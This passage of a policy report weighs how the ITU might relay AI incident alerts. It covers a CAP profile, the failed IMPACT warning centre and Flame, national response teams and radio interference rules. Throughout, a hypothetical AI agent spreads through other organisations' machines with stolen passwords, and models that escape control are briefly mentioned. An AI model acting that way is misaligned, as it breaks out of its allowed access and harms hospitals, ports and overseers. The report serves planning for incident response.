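CAP doesn't need replacing. An AI profile, meaning a set of extra rules for using the standard for one purpose, could fix most of the weaknesses in the format. It should include at least these rules:

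- Every alert has a digital signature. If the recipient's software can't verify it, an official calls the sender on a known number before disconnecting anything.
- Parameters have fixed names for the AI system, its version, its developer and the confidence that AI caused the incident.
- The sender always gives an expiry time and describes the affected products or networks as well as any places.
- The technical details go in a separate STIX file with its own list of recipients.

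The alert body would also need a secure way to distribute the keys for checking signatures, and a channel that keeps restricted messages off public feeds. A profile can require both, but the ITU or another organisation would have to run them.

Writing the rules should be feasible, since the ITU's members already want it to develop AI standards and the ITU approved CAP in about five months. But the 2007 text was a finished standard that had been tested for years, so a new profile would probably take longer. The alert body could test a draft before it is approved. Using CAP's "Exercise" status, it could send the freight company's case to volunteer governments on a Saturday night and count how many officials replied.

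## What became of the ITU's cyber threat response centre?

The ITU has already tried to offer governments a global warning service for dangerous software. From 2008 it worked with the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), a non-profit organisation in Cyberjaya, Malaysia. IMPACT designed its Global Response Centre to detect cyberattacks early, warn governments and put them in touch with experts. By October 2013 the partnership had 146 members, but its work stopped in 2016, and IMPACT had dissolved by early 2018. No other ITU project has come as close to being an alert body. The project's plans are well documented, but there is much less evidence of what it did.

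### A Malaysian centre with a UN partner

Malaysia's prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, announced the partnership, IMPACT, at a technology congress in Texas in 2006. Its name then ended in "Cyber-Terrorism". Scoop's *UN Telecomm Agency Partners with Global Coalition to Combat Cyber Threats* still used that name when reporting the agreement that the ITU and IMPACT signed in Bangkok on September 3, 2008. The agreement made IMPACT's headquarters the home of the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, a programme that Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's Secretary-General, had launched the year before. The programme covered cybercrime law, technical measures, national institutions, training and international cooperation. Badawi and Touré opened the headquarters in March 2009. UN News' *UN-backed anti-cyber-threat coalition launches headquarters in Malaysia* describes IMPACT as a joint effort by governments,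 industry leaders and cybersecurity experts.

The ITU's development bureau dealt with Member States and identified their needs. IMPACT provided "all the necessary technical support, expertise and resources", according to the ITU's (2009) briefing for governments in the Americas. The ITU therefore depended on IMPACT for nearly all the daily work of a warning service.

IMPACT described itself as funded by grants and contributions. It is unclear how much of the money came from Malaysia, but the country clearly had influence. IMPACT (2009) lists Malaysia's prime minister as chair of its advisory board from 2008 to 2011. The board also included the heads of two antivirus companies, Eugene Kaspersky of Russia's Kaspersky Lab and Steve Chang of Trend Micro. Both companies were partners of the centre, along with Symantec and F-Secure. Microsoft, Cisco and Dell supported the wider partnership.

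In May 2011 the ITU and IMPACT signed a closer cooperation agreement. IMPACT then began calling itself the ITU's "cybersecurity executing arm", a phrase from the headline of its Newswire announcement, *IMPACT AS ITU's Cybersecurity Executing Arm*.

### What the centre offered

One of the Global Response Centre's two main tools was the Network Early Warning System (NEWS), a feed that combined data from dozens of public and private security sources and displayed it as charts, maps and tables. Officials could use it to see how serious the current threats were, where attacks were coming from and how to reduce the damage. They could also upload a suspicious file for IMPACT's experts to analyse.

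The other tool, the Electronically Secure Collaborative Application Platform for Experts (ESCAPE), resembled a private social network for security specialists. It included a database of technical experts, national response teams and government officials with the authority to act. A country under attack could describe its problem there and assemble a team from other countries, companies and universities. In return, each member had to nominate at least one person from its own response team to help others.

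Members could choose between two packages:

| Service | Introductory | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the NEWS feed | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts on ESCAPE | 5 | 100 |
| Help from the network's experts | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the centre's own analysts | No | Yes |
| Emergency notices by email and telephone | No | Yes |
| People the country must nominate | 1 | 5 |

Emergency notices came only with the standard package. A country on the introductory package had to log in and check the charts to learn of an attack. The ITU briefing also sets no target time for sending a notice and does not specify who would decide that an attack was an emergency. How fast to send an alert and who makes that decision are among the hardest questions for an AI alert body.

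### Who joined, and what they used

Joining was easy, as the ITU sent governments a prepared letter with a blank for the country's name and a list of services the country might want. By September 2009, 30 countries had formally joined, but only five could use the centre's platform: Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Zambia. The ITU expected to have the centre working in 50 countries by the end of that year.

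Membership figures from this period need some care. Subramaniam (2010), a presentation by the centre's manager, includes a diagram with 191 partner countries, roughly the ITU's whole membership. But the same slides also list the countries that had confirmed. IMPACT announced a total of "130-odd" in 2011, and the ITU (2012) counted 142 a year later.

The first 30 members included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Israel and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France or the United Kingdom. Italy had joined by April 2010. Later membership totals don't list the countries, so it is unclear whether any of those seven joined afterwards. If they did not, the centre had no official contact with the governments that knew most about serious cyberattacks and had probably launched some of them, although it did receive data from companies based in those countries.

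The best account of what members got from the partnership comes from the ITU Council's June 2013 meeting, where Marco Obiso, the ITU's cybersecurity coordinator, said that 145 countries had joined and had access to the centre. According to the ITU (2013), the partnership had by then assessed whether 41 countries were ready to set up a national computer incident response team (CIRT), which handles cyberattacks and shares warnings about them. It had set up teams in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Montenegro and Zambia, and ten more countries had contributed money towards their own. It had also run practice exercises for 18 countries, and Oman had agreed to host a regional centre for the Arab states.

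All of this is training and advice. The ITU's summary of the meeting has no figures for how often officials logged in, how many emergency notices the centre sent or how many attacks it helped stop. Many Council members praised the partnership, but some asked how it related to other bodies, including the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, where established response teams already exchanged information. The head of the ITU's development bureau replied that the partnership was open to everyone.

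### The Flame warning

The ITU's best-known cyber warning came in May 2012. That spring, officials in Tehran had reported that an unknown program was destroying data on Iranian computers. Investigators called it Wiper. The ITU asked Kaspersky Lab to look into it, and the company's analysts found a different program, which they named Flame.

Flame was a spying tool that could record conversations through a computer's microphone, take screenshots, copy documents and collect information from nearby Bluetooth devices. Kaspersky Lab's *The Flame* puts its size at almost 20 megabytes, about 20 times that of Stuxnet, the program that had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The analysts concluded that a government must have sponsored it but could not tell which one. They counted 382 infected computers in seven places, including 189 in Iran and 98 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, according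 to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia computer experts who detected Flame malware issue warning* (2012). The company thought the true number could be in the thousands.

Kaspersky Lab's discovery was real. Iran's national response team and CrySyS Lab, a research group in Budapest, had described the same program under other names, so it is hard to argue that the company invented or seriously misidentified the threat.

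The ITU's role was smaller than some headlines implied. It later gave journalists an internal document that TPM's *Why The U.N. Cares So Much About Flame Malware* quotes at length. According to this document, there was an alert about Wiper in early May, and Kaspersky Lab then helped with the analysis free of charge. The ITU had asked for help but had not commissioned the work. Neither Kaspersky's account nor the ITU's public statement mentions any analysis by the centre in Cyberjaya.

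Kaspersky Lab published its findings on Flame by May 28. The next day Obiso told Reuters that the ITU was about to send its members a confidential warning, "the most serious (cyber) warning we have ever put out". Reuters' *International Telecommunications Union to issue warning to member nations* reports that the warning would describe Flame as a dangerous espionage tool that attackers could use against critical infrastructure. The ITU also planned to collect samples and track how the program spread. Kaspersky Lab announced that the ITU would alert governments through the IMPACT network of 142 countries. On May 31 the ITU issued a public statement in which Touré called early warning of new threats "vital".

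Neither the text of the confidential warning nor the date it was sent seems to be public, so it is impossible to say whether it contained anything that governments could not already read on Kaspersky Lab's website. It was also odd to tell a news agency about a confidential warning before sending it. This alerted the people behind Flame that governments would soon be looking for it, although Kaspersky Lab's own publication had already done so.

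The ITU's record on speed is mixed. If the Wiper alert went out in early May, analysts took less than a month to find and describe Flame, one of the most complicated spying programs anyone had seen. The ITU then reacted within about a day. But Kaspersky Lab was sure that Flame had been in use since at least March 2010, so the warning came more than two years after the spying began. Most of that time passed before anyone detected Flame, and the centre's data feed was supposed to speed up detection. The feed could show only what its suppliers had noticed, and Kaspersky Lab reported that no security software had detected Flame.

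### How experts and governments reacted

Several American security experts thought the warning was exaggerated. Jeff Moss, an adviser to the US Department of Homeland Security, told Reuters that the ITU and Kaspersky Lab were "over-reacting". Marcus Carey of the security company Rapid7 complained that people seemed to call every new piece of malicious software the worst ever. Obiso considered Flame a much more serious threat than Stuxnet, which had sabotaged machinery. But an analyst at Kaspersky Lab told the Los Angeles Times that the company did not yet know whether Flame could destroy anything. The warning went to 142 countries, although only a few hundred infections were known and nearly all of them were in the Middle East. It was probably too alarming for most of the recipients, but it was reasonable for the countries with infected computers.

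Other critics were more concerned about who had sent the warning. GBH's *Flame Virus Fuels Political Heat Over Cyber Threats* (2012) reports that the program had apparently targeted Iran, and that many people assumed the United States or Israel had built it. The New York Times had just reported that two American presidents had authorised cyberattacks on Iran. Sceptics noted that the ITU had never drawn attention to threats from Russia or China, and that its analysis came from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company whose founder was close to the Russian government. Jeffrey Carr, who wrote a book on cyberwarfare, called the analysis "overblown" and thought politics might explain it. Carr's *Flame, Russia and the ITU* (2012) adds that Kaspersky Lab needed licences from Russian security agencies to sell to the Russian state, which gave the company a reason to keep the government happy.

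Kaspersky Lab also stood to gain commercially. It was sponsoring the ITU's trade fair in Dubai that October, where Eugene Kaspersky was to give a keynote speech. The ITU mentioned both facts in its public statement about Flame, which made a security warning read partly like an advertisement. Obiso told GBH that the ITU had no interest in geopolitics and that the company's nationality was irrelevant. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and other analysts' work supports the company's main finding. But a government that distrusted Russia could not easily tell from the ITU's statement whether anyone else had checked the analysis.

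The US Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it had received notice of the program and was studying its possible effects on the United States, but declined to answer specific questions. In the same week, Democrats and Republicans at a House committee hearing agreed that the ITU should not gain more control over the internet. They were mainly worried about a treaty conference planned for December. An ITU spokesman nevertheless reminded a reporter that world leaders had made the organisation "sole facilitator" for building confidence in cybersecurity. *United Nations views Flame as cybersecurity opportunity* (McCullagh, 2012) quotes James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought that the UN could reasonably run a cybersecurity institution but that "nobody trusts the ITU".

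Iran's government had reported the original attacks, but Obiso said that it had not given Kaspersky Lab a sample of Wiper, the main piece of evidence. The ITU had no power to demand one, and the investigators never found the program they had set out to find.

### How the partnership ended

In October 2013 members of the partnership met in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, whose president, Blaise Compaoré, by then chaired the advisory board. The meeting's declaration is the clearest public evidence of what had gone wrong. The participants praised the partnership's work but agreed that the ITU and IMPACT could no longer deal with 146 members one by one. They wanted governments to have a say in decisions and contribute money so that the partnership could serve every member "in a consistent and continuous manner", which implies that it had not been doing so.

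The ITU (2013) promised to circulate a plan for governance and funding before the end of the year, and the participants hoped to carry it out in early 2014. It is unclear what happened to the plan. The next firm information is a short notice in *Global partnership*, on the ITU's website. It states that all activities with IMPACT ended in 2016, once the remaining projects were complete, and that IMPACT announced its formal dissolution at the beginning of 2018. The dissolution immediately terminated IMPACT's agreements with the ITU.

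The notice gives no reasons and does not mention what happened to the building, the database of experts or the members' accounts. The Ouagadougou declaration suggests that a shortage of steady funding was the most likely cause, but it predates the centre's end by more than two years. Political distrust may also have contributed. Governments that suspected the ITU of favouring Russia were unlikely to pay for a centre that relied on Kaspersky Lab, though no participant appears to have given this as the reason.

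### One host country and a few vendors

Relying on Malaysia made the programme easy to start. A single government championed the project, and the ITU had a headquarters for its programme within a year of signing the agreement. But IMPACT was a separate organisation with its own management, and it hosted the hardware and software that introductory members used. When it closed, the ITU had no warning centre of its own. An AI alert service at the ITU would be safer if the Secretariat owned the contact list and the means of sending messages, and if a second site in another country could take over. Members would also have to agree on regular contributions at the start. The partners in IMPACT raised the subject only after five years.

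With the companies' data, the centre could offer small countries information they could never have collected themselves, and Kaspersky Lab's free work on Flame was probably very valuable. But the ITU showed no sign of being able to check the results with its own staff, so its credibility depended on Kaspersky Lab's. It could have reduced this problem by citing CrySyS Lab's work in its public statement, or by asking an American partner such as Symantec for a second opinion before it spoke to the press.

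An AI alert body would find this harder. An antivirus company normally reports on software that somebody else wrote, and several competitors can examine the same file. A frontier AI developer would be reporting on its own product, so the alert body might have only the developer's word on whether the freight company's agent ran on its model. The obvious check would be to ask a national AI safety institute that had already tested the model.

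Many countries joined voluntarily, but their membership gave little certainty about what any of them would do. Signing the letter did not commit governments to report attacks, share samples or answer a call at night. It did commit them to nominate someone from a response team, but many had no such team. For an alert body, the number of members who reply to a test message would be a better measure than the number who have joined.

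### Was it really for countries without their own defences?

Supporters can fairly reply that critics are judging the partnership by the wrong standard. Zambia and Burkina Faso had much more to gain than the United States, which did not need a centre in Malaysia to learn about malicious software, and both got a national response team through the partnership. The ITU also ran a project for the 49 countries that the UN classed as least developed, and IMPACT offered scholarships for training by the SANS Institute, a respected American provider. At the Council in 2013, Obiso described the partnership mainly as help for countries that had no institutions to deal with cyberattacks. By that standard it had real results, and the ITU still helps countries to set up response teams.

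The defence is weaker for the Global Response Centre, because the ITU had promised "the foremost cyber threat resource centre in the world", with real-time warnings and help during crises, which went well beyond training. Four completed response teams after almost five years is also a modest total for an alliance of 145 countries, although such teams take time to build and ten more were on the way.

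An AI alert service could serve the same countries. A hospital in Zambia would benefit from a warning about the freight company's agent even if the United States and China had no use for the service. But the service would still need information from those two governments.

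## Could national computer incident response teams relay AI alerts?

National computer incident response teams (CIRTs) could relay an AI alert well if the danger spreads through computer networks, but they would be a poor choice for most other AI emergencies. About 140 countries have a CIRT, and these teams already send urgent warnings to hospitals, banks and phone companies. Helping countries set them up is the part of the ITU's cyber work that outlasted IMPACT. However, the ITU mainly builds and trains the teams, while other organisations run the networks the teams use to warn each other.

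### What a CIRT does

On a typical day, the staff of a CIRT (called a CERT or CSIRT in some countries) might sort through new reports, examine a suspicious file and check whether the same attack has hit anyone else. If a widely used product has a security flaw, they publish advice on fixing it and may phone the operators most at risk. Many teams also run awareness campaigns, collect data and promote security standards, according to the ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024).

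National computer incident response teams (CIRTs) sit in different parts of government. Colombia's reports to the defence ministry and Chile's belongs to a national cybersecurity agency (Palacios 2025). Botswana's sits under the communications regulator. In a presentation, Palacios argues that teams placed higher in government get better results, and describes their authority as "not absolute". A CIRT often can only advise, not order, a hospital to disconnect a machine.

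Teams warn each other by encrypted email, by telephone and through shared databases of attack traces. The sender usually marks each message under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely the recipient may share it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the labels. The last column of the table applies them to the freight company's agent.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use |
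|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients | The name of a customer whose account the agent is using |
| Amber+Strict | The recipient's organisation | A flaw in the supplier's login system that nobody has fixed |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Network addresses that hospitals and ports should block |
| Green | The wider security community | A description of how the agent spreads |
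| Clear | Anyone | Advice to change supplier passwords |

A national CIRT's "clients" include the organisations it protects, so Amber would suit most of an AI alert's technical details. If a developer marked its whole report Red, the relay would stop until somebody persuaded the developer to choose another label. The labels are only a convention, so a recipient can ignore them and forward anything.

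### How the ITU supports the teams

The ITU helps countries in four phases: assessing whether a country is ready for a CIRT, designing the team, setting it up and improving it later. The ITU has completed assessments for more than 80 countries, including 33 in Africa, 18 in the Americas and 16 in Asia and the Pacific, according to its *National CIRT*. It has set up teams in 15 countries, up from four by mid-2013. The ITU also gives a total of 17 countries for teams "established or enhanced", but that counts Kenya and Barbados twice.

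Most countries built their teams without the ITU. The programme counts 143 national CIRTs worldwide. In the 2024 index, which uses slightly different data, 139 countries had a team, up from 109 in the 2021 edition, and 55 had none. The ITU plans the next edition for late 2027, according to its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026).

Every region has some national teams, and the gaps follow income more closely than geography. In the index, 89% of high-income countries have a national CIRT, compared with 46% of low-income countries. Small island states and landlocked developing countries also struggle to find the staff and money. In 2025 the ITU had projects under way in the Bahamas, Bermuda, Honduras, Suriname, the Gambia and Kyrgyzstan, and it carried out assessments in Nauru and Palau. An alert service that relied only on CIRTs would therefore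 miss many of the countries least able to find out about an AI emergency by themselves.

Two resolutions support this work. The development conference's Resolution 69 is the basis for the ITU's guide to setting up a team (ITU, 2021). The standardization assembly's Resolution 58 supports creating and improving CIRTs where governments request it. Its current text (ITU, 2024) also encourages the Standardization Sector to develop tools that help teams share information about incidents. Such tools are fairly close to what an AI alert would require, but they would not oblige teams to share information.

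The ITU also tests the teams in exercises called CyberDrills. It has held more than 58, involving over 160 countries, according to its *CyberDrills*. A regional drill typically begins with two days of workshops and a one-day conference. Participants then spend two days using a training platform to investigate simulated attacks and work out how to contain them. The 2026 programme included drills in Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Papua New Guinea, with another planned for North Macedonia in December, but the ITU cancelled the global drill planned for Dubai in May.

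The drills probably make the teams more skilled, and they let officials meet people they may later need to call. But they are a weak test of an alert service, because participants know the date months ahead and are already at their screens when the simulated attack begins.

### Should the mandate cover AI incidents?

In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose extending the ITU's support for CIRTs to AI incidents that are not cyberattacks. Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications and Nene at a defence technology institute. They write about AI that helps run phone and data networks, for example by directing traffic or predicting which equipment will fail. They do not discuss frontier models that escape control or help somebody make a weapon.

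They define a telecommunications AI incident as an event or malfunction involving AI systems in telecommunication networks or services, whether malicious or accidental. It must directly or indirectly lead to at least one of these results:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecommunication functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
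- harm to people, property or the environment

Some of these incidents are also cyberattacks, as when an attacker tricks an AI system meant to detect intruders. Others are data protection breaches, as when a system works out customers' habits without their consent. Agarwal and Nene are most concerned about incidents that are neither. For example, an AI system might restart network equipment at the busiest time of day, or give one region worse service because it misread demand.

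India has no general AI law, so they examined its rules on telecommunications, cybersecurity and personal data. They found four gaps:

1. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 and its rules require reports only of security risks.
2. The rules for India's national response team and the data protection law cover AI failures only if these also breach security or expose personal data.
3. Legislators did not design any of these laws for the ways in which autonomous systems fail.
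4. The laws concentrate on responding to each incident and do little to help operators learn from a series of them.

The gaps matter less for alerts than for long-term safety. Agarwal and Nene accept that India's existing rules would cover an AI failure that caused a complete network outage. The freight company's agent would almost certainly qualify too, because it uses stolen passwords to enter other organisations' machines. Most incidents outside the rules are slow or minor, and few would justify an emergency alert to officials in another country. Agarwal and Nene's definition is also too broad to use as a trigger for alerts, since almost any flawed AI system could produce an "unpredictable outcome".

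They argue only briefly for the ITU, saying that it already supports CIRTs, that AI incidents in telecommunications often cross borders, and that a UN-backed body could standardise reporting and improve the response. They do not explain how a warning would travel or what the extra work would cost. Within India, they would send the reports to the telecommunications regulator or a government engineering centre, not to the national response team. A relay that ran only through CIRTs would then bypass the Indian office that held the evidence.

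Governments could extend the mandate by revising Resolutions 58 and 69, without amending a treaty. This would let the ITU train CIRTs to recognise AI incidents, but it would give the teams no new powers at home, because those come from national law.

### An alert from developer to hospital

Suppose the developer of the model behind the freight company's agent is the first to notice a problem. The relay would have five steps:

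1. The developer sees that several customers' accounts are running the same agent, apparently with stolen passwords. It blocks the accounts, saves the logs and reports to its national authority. The agent may already have moved to other accounts.
2. The national authority checks the report, removes the customers' names, marks the rest Amber and sends it to the alert body. It also informs its own CIRT, which may have heard nothing from the developer.
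3. The alert body compares the report with others it has received and decides whether to issue an alert. If it does, it sends a short message to every government and a technical file to the CIRTs.
4. Each CIRT confirms receipt, checks that the message is genuine and searches its own records for the agent's network addresses. It works out which hospitals, ports and other critical operators use the infected supplier, and telephones them.
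5. The operators cut their links to the supplier, change passwords and tell the CIRT what they have found. The CIRT passes new traces to the alert body, which updates the alert.

A CIRT is most useful at the fourth step. Ghana's team, for example, might know which of the country's hospitals buy services from a particular supplier and whom to call there, which an office in Geneva would not.

CIRTs could also relay information to the alert body. The port and the hospital would probably call their own CIRTs before anybody suspected an AI agent. If the two teams shared their traces and found the same stolen passwords, they might discover the link between the incidents before the developer did. This could be the teams' most valuable contribution to an alert body that has no right to a developer's logs.

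### Where the relay could stall

The first delay could come before any CIRT is involved. If a developer reports to California under SB 53, the state would still have to inform somebody at national level. A CIRT has no general authority over AI developers, least of all foreign ones. Zambia's team could ask an American company for its logs, but the company could refuse or not reply.

Round-the-clock staffing is another problem. Ghana has a national service that takes reports at all hours, according to a United Nations transcript, but a team of five or six people cannot easily cover nights and weekends. An AI alert service would also add to the many channels that small countries already have to watch. At a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026, Vanuatu's delegate listed a UN contact directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime convention, direct links between response teams,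 and regional arrangements. The delegate complained that "the same handful of officials" often have to run them all, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications*.

Few of those officials are likely to be AI specialists. Agarwal and Nene list a shortage of staff who can assess AI incidents among the main barriers to reporting, and note that the inner workings of many AI models make the cause of a failure unusually hard to find. Their lack of expertise matters less if the alert is specific, because a duty officer can tell a port to cut its link to a supplier without understanding language models. But the port will soon ask whether it can safely reconnect, and the officer may not know whether the agent could return by another route.

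The relay works worst for incidents that are not cyberattacks. For the biological weapon made offline, a CIRT would have no network traces to search for and no reason to know the right person at the health ministry. It could forward the message, but that might add hours of delay for no benefit. Other cases would be harder to recognise. If an AI system caused a phone outage by mistake, a CIRT might find no attacker and close the case.

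The theft of model weights causes no visible damage, but CIRTs could still handle it because it is a cyberattack and they are used to tracing stolen data. For other incidents without visible damage, each government would have to name a second contact, perhaps in its health ministry or AI safety institute, and the alert body would have to decide which contact to use before sending an alert.

### Two networks that already exist

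Response teams can already reach each other through FIRST. Its members include company teams as well as national ones, which helps with AI alerts because much of the evidence belongs to companies. In the 2024 index, 98 countries reported that they belonged to FIRST or appeared in the listings of TF-CSIRT, a European network, and six more were joining. Regional networks such as AfricaCERT and APCERT, which covers the Asia-Pacific, also connect teams. The index gives inconsistent figures for how many countries take part in these regional networks, with 83 in its summary and 115 in the main text.

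FIRST can also suspend members, as it did with its Russian and Belarusian teams in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. One of them was the industrial security team of Kaspersky, the company whose analysts had found Flame. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) said the decision harmed the whole industry by undermining trust between experts. Other members may have trusted the network more without the Russian teams. Either way, a service that relied on FIRST could lose contact with a country during a war, when a misunderstood AI incident would be especially dangerous.

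The second network is the UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, which lists diplomats and technical officials other governments can contact about a cyber incident. A UN expert group mentioned national contact points in 2013, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened the directory in May 2024 with 92 countries participating. Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) puts the number at over 120 by October 2025.

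To test whether the contacts would respond, the disarmament office emailed them a few weeks after the directory's launch and asked for a reply within 24 hours (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). That limit is reasonable for a diplomatic question but far too long for an AI emergency. In March 2025 the office also ran a simulation for the contacts with the ITU and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The email tests are still worth repeating because contact details go out of date, as UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023) warned before the directory opened.

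Governments have deliberately kept the directory modest. The United States and China were among those that initially had doubts about it, and states later raised concerns about adding a real-time information-sharing platform. They have yet to agree on a standard message template. Dominioni found that practical steps such as tests and exercises became acceptable once governments could present them as improvements to the directory. Supporters of AI alerts might do better to propose an AI exercise for the existing contacts than to ask for a new network.

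| | FIRST | UN contact directory | ITU support for CIRTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Response teams of governments, companies and other organisations | Diplomatic and technical officials | Mainly national CIRTs, at their governments' request |
| Reach | 98 countries, including those listed by TF-CSIRT | Over 120 countries | Over 160 countries in CyberDrills |
| Main purpose | Technical cooperation between teams | Contact between governments during a cyber incident | Setting up, training and testing teams |
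| Main weakness for AI alerts | Can suspend a country's teams | First test allowed 24 hours for a reply | No live warning channel |

### What would the ITU add?

The ITU would add little for countries with strong teams. Germany's or Japan's CIRT can already exchange warnings with its counterparts, and a message sent through the ITU could arrive later than a direct call. Governments at the July 2026 meeting were wary of duplication. The Netherlands wanted the UN directory to supplement channels that already work, and Australia warned against overwhelming the contacts of smaller states with requests. Argentina doubted that regular tests would be enough, because governments also need the confidence to use the directory in a real incident.

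Russia's proposals were more ambitious. According to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), its delegation called for a better directory and announced a plan for cyber exercises under UN auspices. The ITU already has experience of such exercises, but a government that distrusts Russia might be less willing to join an expanded programme if Russia appeared to be behind it.

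Countries with new or small teams have more to gain. Tonga's delegate said the country received help quickly after a 2025 attack on its health system because of existing relationships. CyberDrills can help build such relationships, and the ITU could add an AI agent to the simulated attacks at little extra cost. It could also write a short procedure for CIRTs on which questions to ask about a suspected AI incident, when to involve an AI specialist and which label to put on the evidence.

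The ITU would do better to send alerts to the technical contacts in the UN directory than to compile another list of the same people. Governments would have to agree to this, and the contacts would have to accept calls at night. The ITU's own contacts would matter most in countries without a CIRT, where the telecommunications regulator could take the call and pass the warning to phone companies. To warn anyone else, the regulator would need a list of hospitals, ports and power stations.

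## How does the ITU handle reports of harmful radio interference?

When a country reports that another country's transmitter is causing harmful interference, the ITU's radio treaty, the Radio Regulations, obliges the other country's government to reply. If the interference continues, the Radio Regulations Board (RRB) can publicly find that the government has broken the rules. This procedure is the closest the ITU has to a system for reporting AI incidents, and its cyber work gives it no similar way to make a government answer. The procedure works fairly well when both governments want to solve the problem, but it has struggled to stop governments that interfere on purpose.

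### Why governments accept the rules

Interference is harmful if it endangers a service that protects lives, such as aircraft navigation, or if it seriously degrades, blocks or repeatedly interrupts any other radio service that follows the Regulations. Minor static on a taxi radio doesn't qualify. The definition applies regardless of the sender's motive, so it covers a badly adjusted transmitter as well as a military jammer.

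Radio waves cross borders, and a country that interferes with its neighbour's stations can expect the same in return. Nearly every government has airports, ships or police forces that interference would disrupt, so governments accept limits on their own transmitters so that others will too. Article 45 of the ITU Constitution requires every station to operate without causing harmful interference to other Member States.

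The Regulations also forbid unnecessary and misleading signals. These include jamming, which drowns out a real signal with noise, and spoofing, which imitates a real signal and can make a ship's navigation system show the wrong position. The rules are weakest for military transmitters. Under Article 48 of the Constitution, governments may run these as they wish and are asked to prevent harmful interference only as far as possible.

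### How a report reaches the Board

Suppose a satellite television company in Luxembourg sees its picture break up. Under Article 15 of the Regulations, the case could go through six steps:

1. The company's engineers record the time, frequency and strength of the unwanted signal and estimate where it comes from.
2. They inform Luxembourg's administration, the ministry or regulator that deals with the ITU. The company cannot start the procedure itself.
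3. The administration fills in the standard form in Appendix 10, which describes the unwanted signal, the affected service and the measurements. It sends the form to the country where the signal seems to originate.
4. That country must acknowledge the report by the quickest means available, which doesn't count as accepting responsibility. It should then investigate and, if one of its stations is the source, stop the signal.
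5. If this fails, Luxembourg can ask for help from the Radiocommunication Bureau, the part of the Secretariat that handles radio matters. The Bureau writes to the other government, helps to identify the source and can arrange a meeting.
6. If the governments still can't settle the case, the Bureau reports to the RRB, which can make recommendations or find a breach.

Engineers can often locate the source without the other country's help. A signal aimed at one satellite also faintly reaches a neighbouring satellite, at a slightly different time and, because the satellites move differently, at a slightly different frequency. Each difference defines a line on the Earth's surface, and the transmitter is near where the lines cross. To locate a jammer that affects receivers on the ground, engineers can take bearings from several places. The ITU has no monitoring stations of its own and depends on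 those of its Member States.

Safety services get faster treatment, because governments undertake to act immediately when they learn of interference with distress and flight-safety frequencies. The country whose receivers are affected can also write directly to the country responsible for the interference. This helps with GPS, because the affected receiver may be in Estonia while the satellite is American. But the rules set no deadline in hours, and in late 2024 the Board complained that governments were slow even to acknowledge reports, according to the ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*.

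For satellite cases, the ITU also runs an online service, the Satellite Interference Reporting and Resolution System, where administrations can file the form, attach measurements and follow the correspondence.

The Board's members serve as individuals and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own countries. They try to reach unanimous decisions, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough. A government that disagrees with them can take the matter to the World Radiocommunication Conference, which revises the Regulations every few years and next meets in 2027. Candidates from the United States and China won seats in the November 2026 elections in Doha, according to *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026). Russia's candidate lost with 58 votes, behind the candidates from Azerbaijan (111) and Kazakhstan (70), according to *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership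 Vote* (The Moscow Times, 2026).

### Persian television and jamming from Iran

After Iran's disputed presidential election in 2009, somebody began jamming satellites that carried the Persian television services of the BBC and Voice of America. The satellites' owner, the French company Eutelsat, traced the signals to Iran, and France complained to the ITU. In March 2010 the Board asked Iran to keep looking for the source and to remove it as an urgent priority.

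The jamming continued. In early 2012 governments strengthened the Regulations by requiring a country that learns of a breach by one of its stations to establish the facts and act, but they added no penalty. In October, Eutelsat was still publicly blaming Iran and asking regulators to do more. That month Eutelsat also took Iranian state channels off its satellites, citing EU sanctions, which was a more tangible consequence than anything the Board could impose.

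The Board's agenda in mid-2026 included a complaint from Iran about Iran International, a Persian-language channel critical of its government, but no interference complaints accusing Iran of jamming satellites. Iran objected to what the channel broadcast, which the Board decided was outside its mandate, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). The Board decided the same about Iran's complaint that the United States and Israel had damaged its telecommunications infrastructure. An alert body would need to be equally strict, because some governments would be tempted to report unwelcome political content as an AI incident.

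### Russia, European television and GPS

In the spring of 2024, viewers of a children's channel in the Netherlands saw Russian war propaganda instead of cartoons. Somebody had sent the satellite a stronger signal, which it relayed in place of the channel. Space Intel Report, a trade publication, reported in July that France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had complained about interference that the satellite operators Eutelsat and SES traced to Russia. The ITU's *Minutes of the 96th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2024) list a submission from Luxembourg. The Board found that the signals appeared to come from ground stations around Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka, and urged Russia to stop any deliberate interference immediately.

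By 2026 Russia was using the same procedure against Ukraine. It reported that deliberate interference from Ukrainian territory had disrupted its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, affecting television, radio and commercial communications. In July 2026 the Board urged Ukraine to follow the rules and asked it to investigate if the interference continued. A government that ignores other countries' reports may still want those countries to respond to its own.

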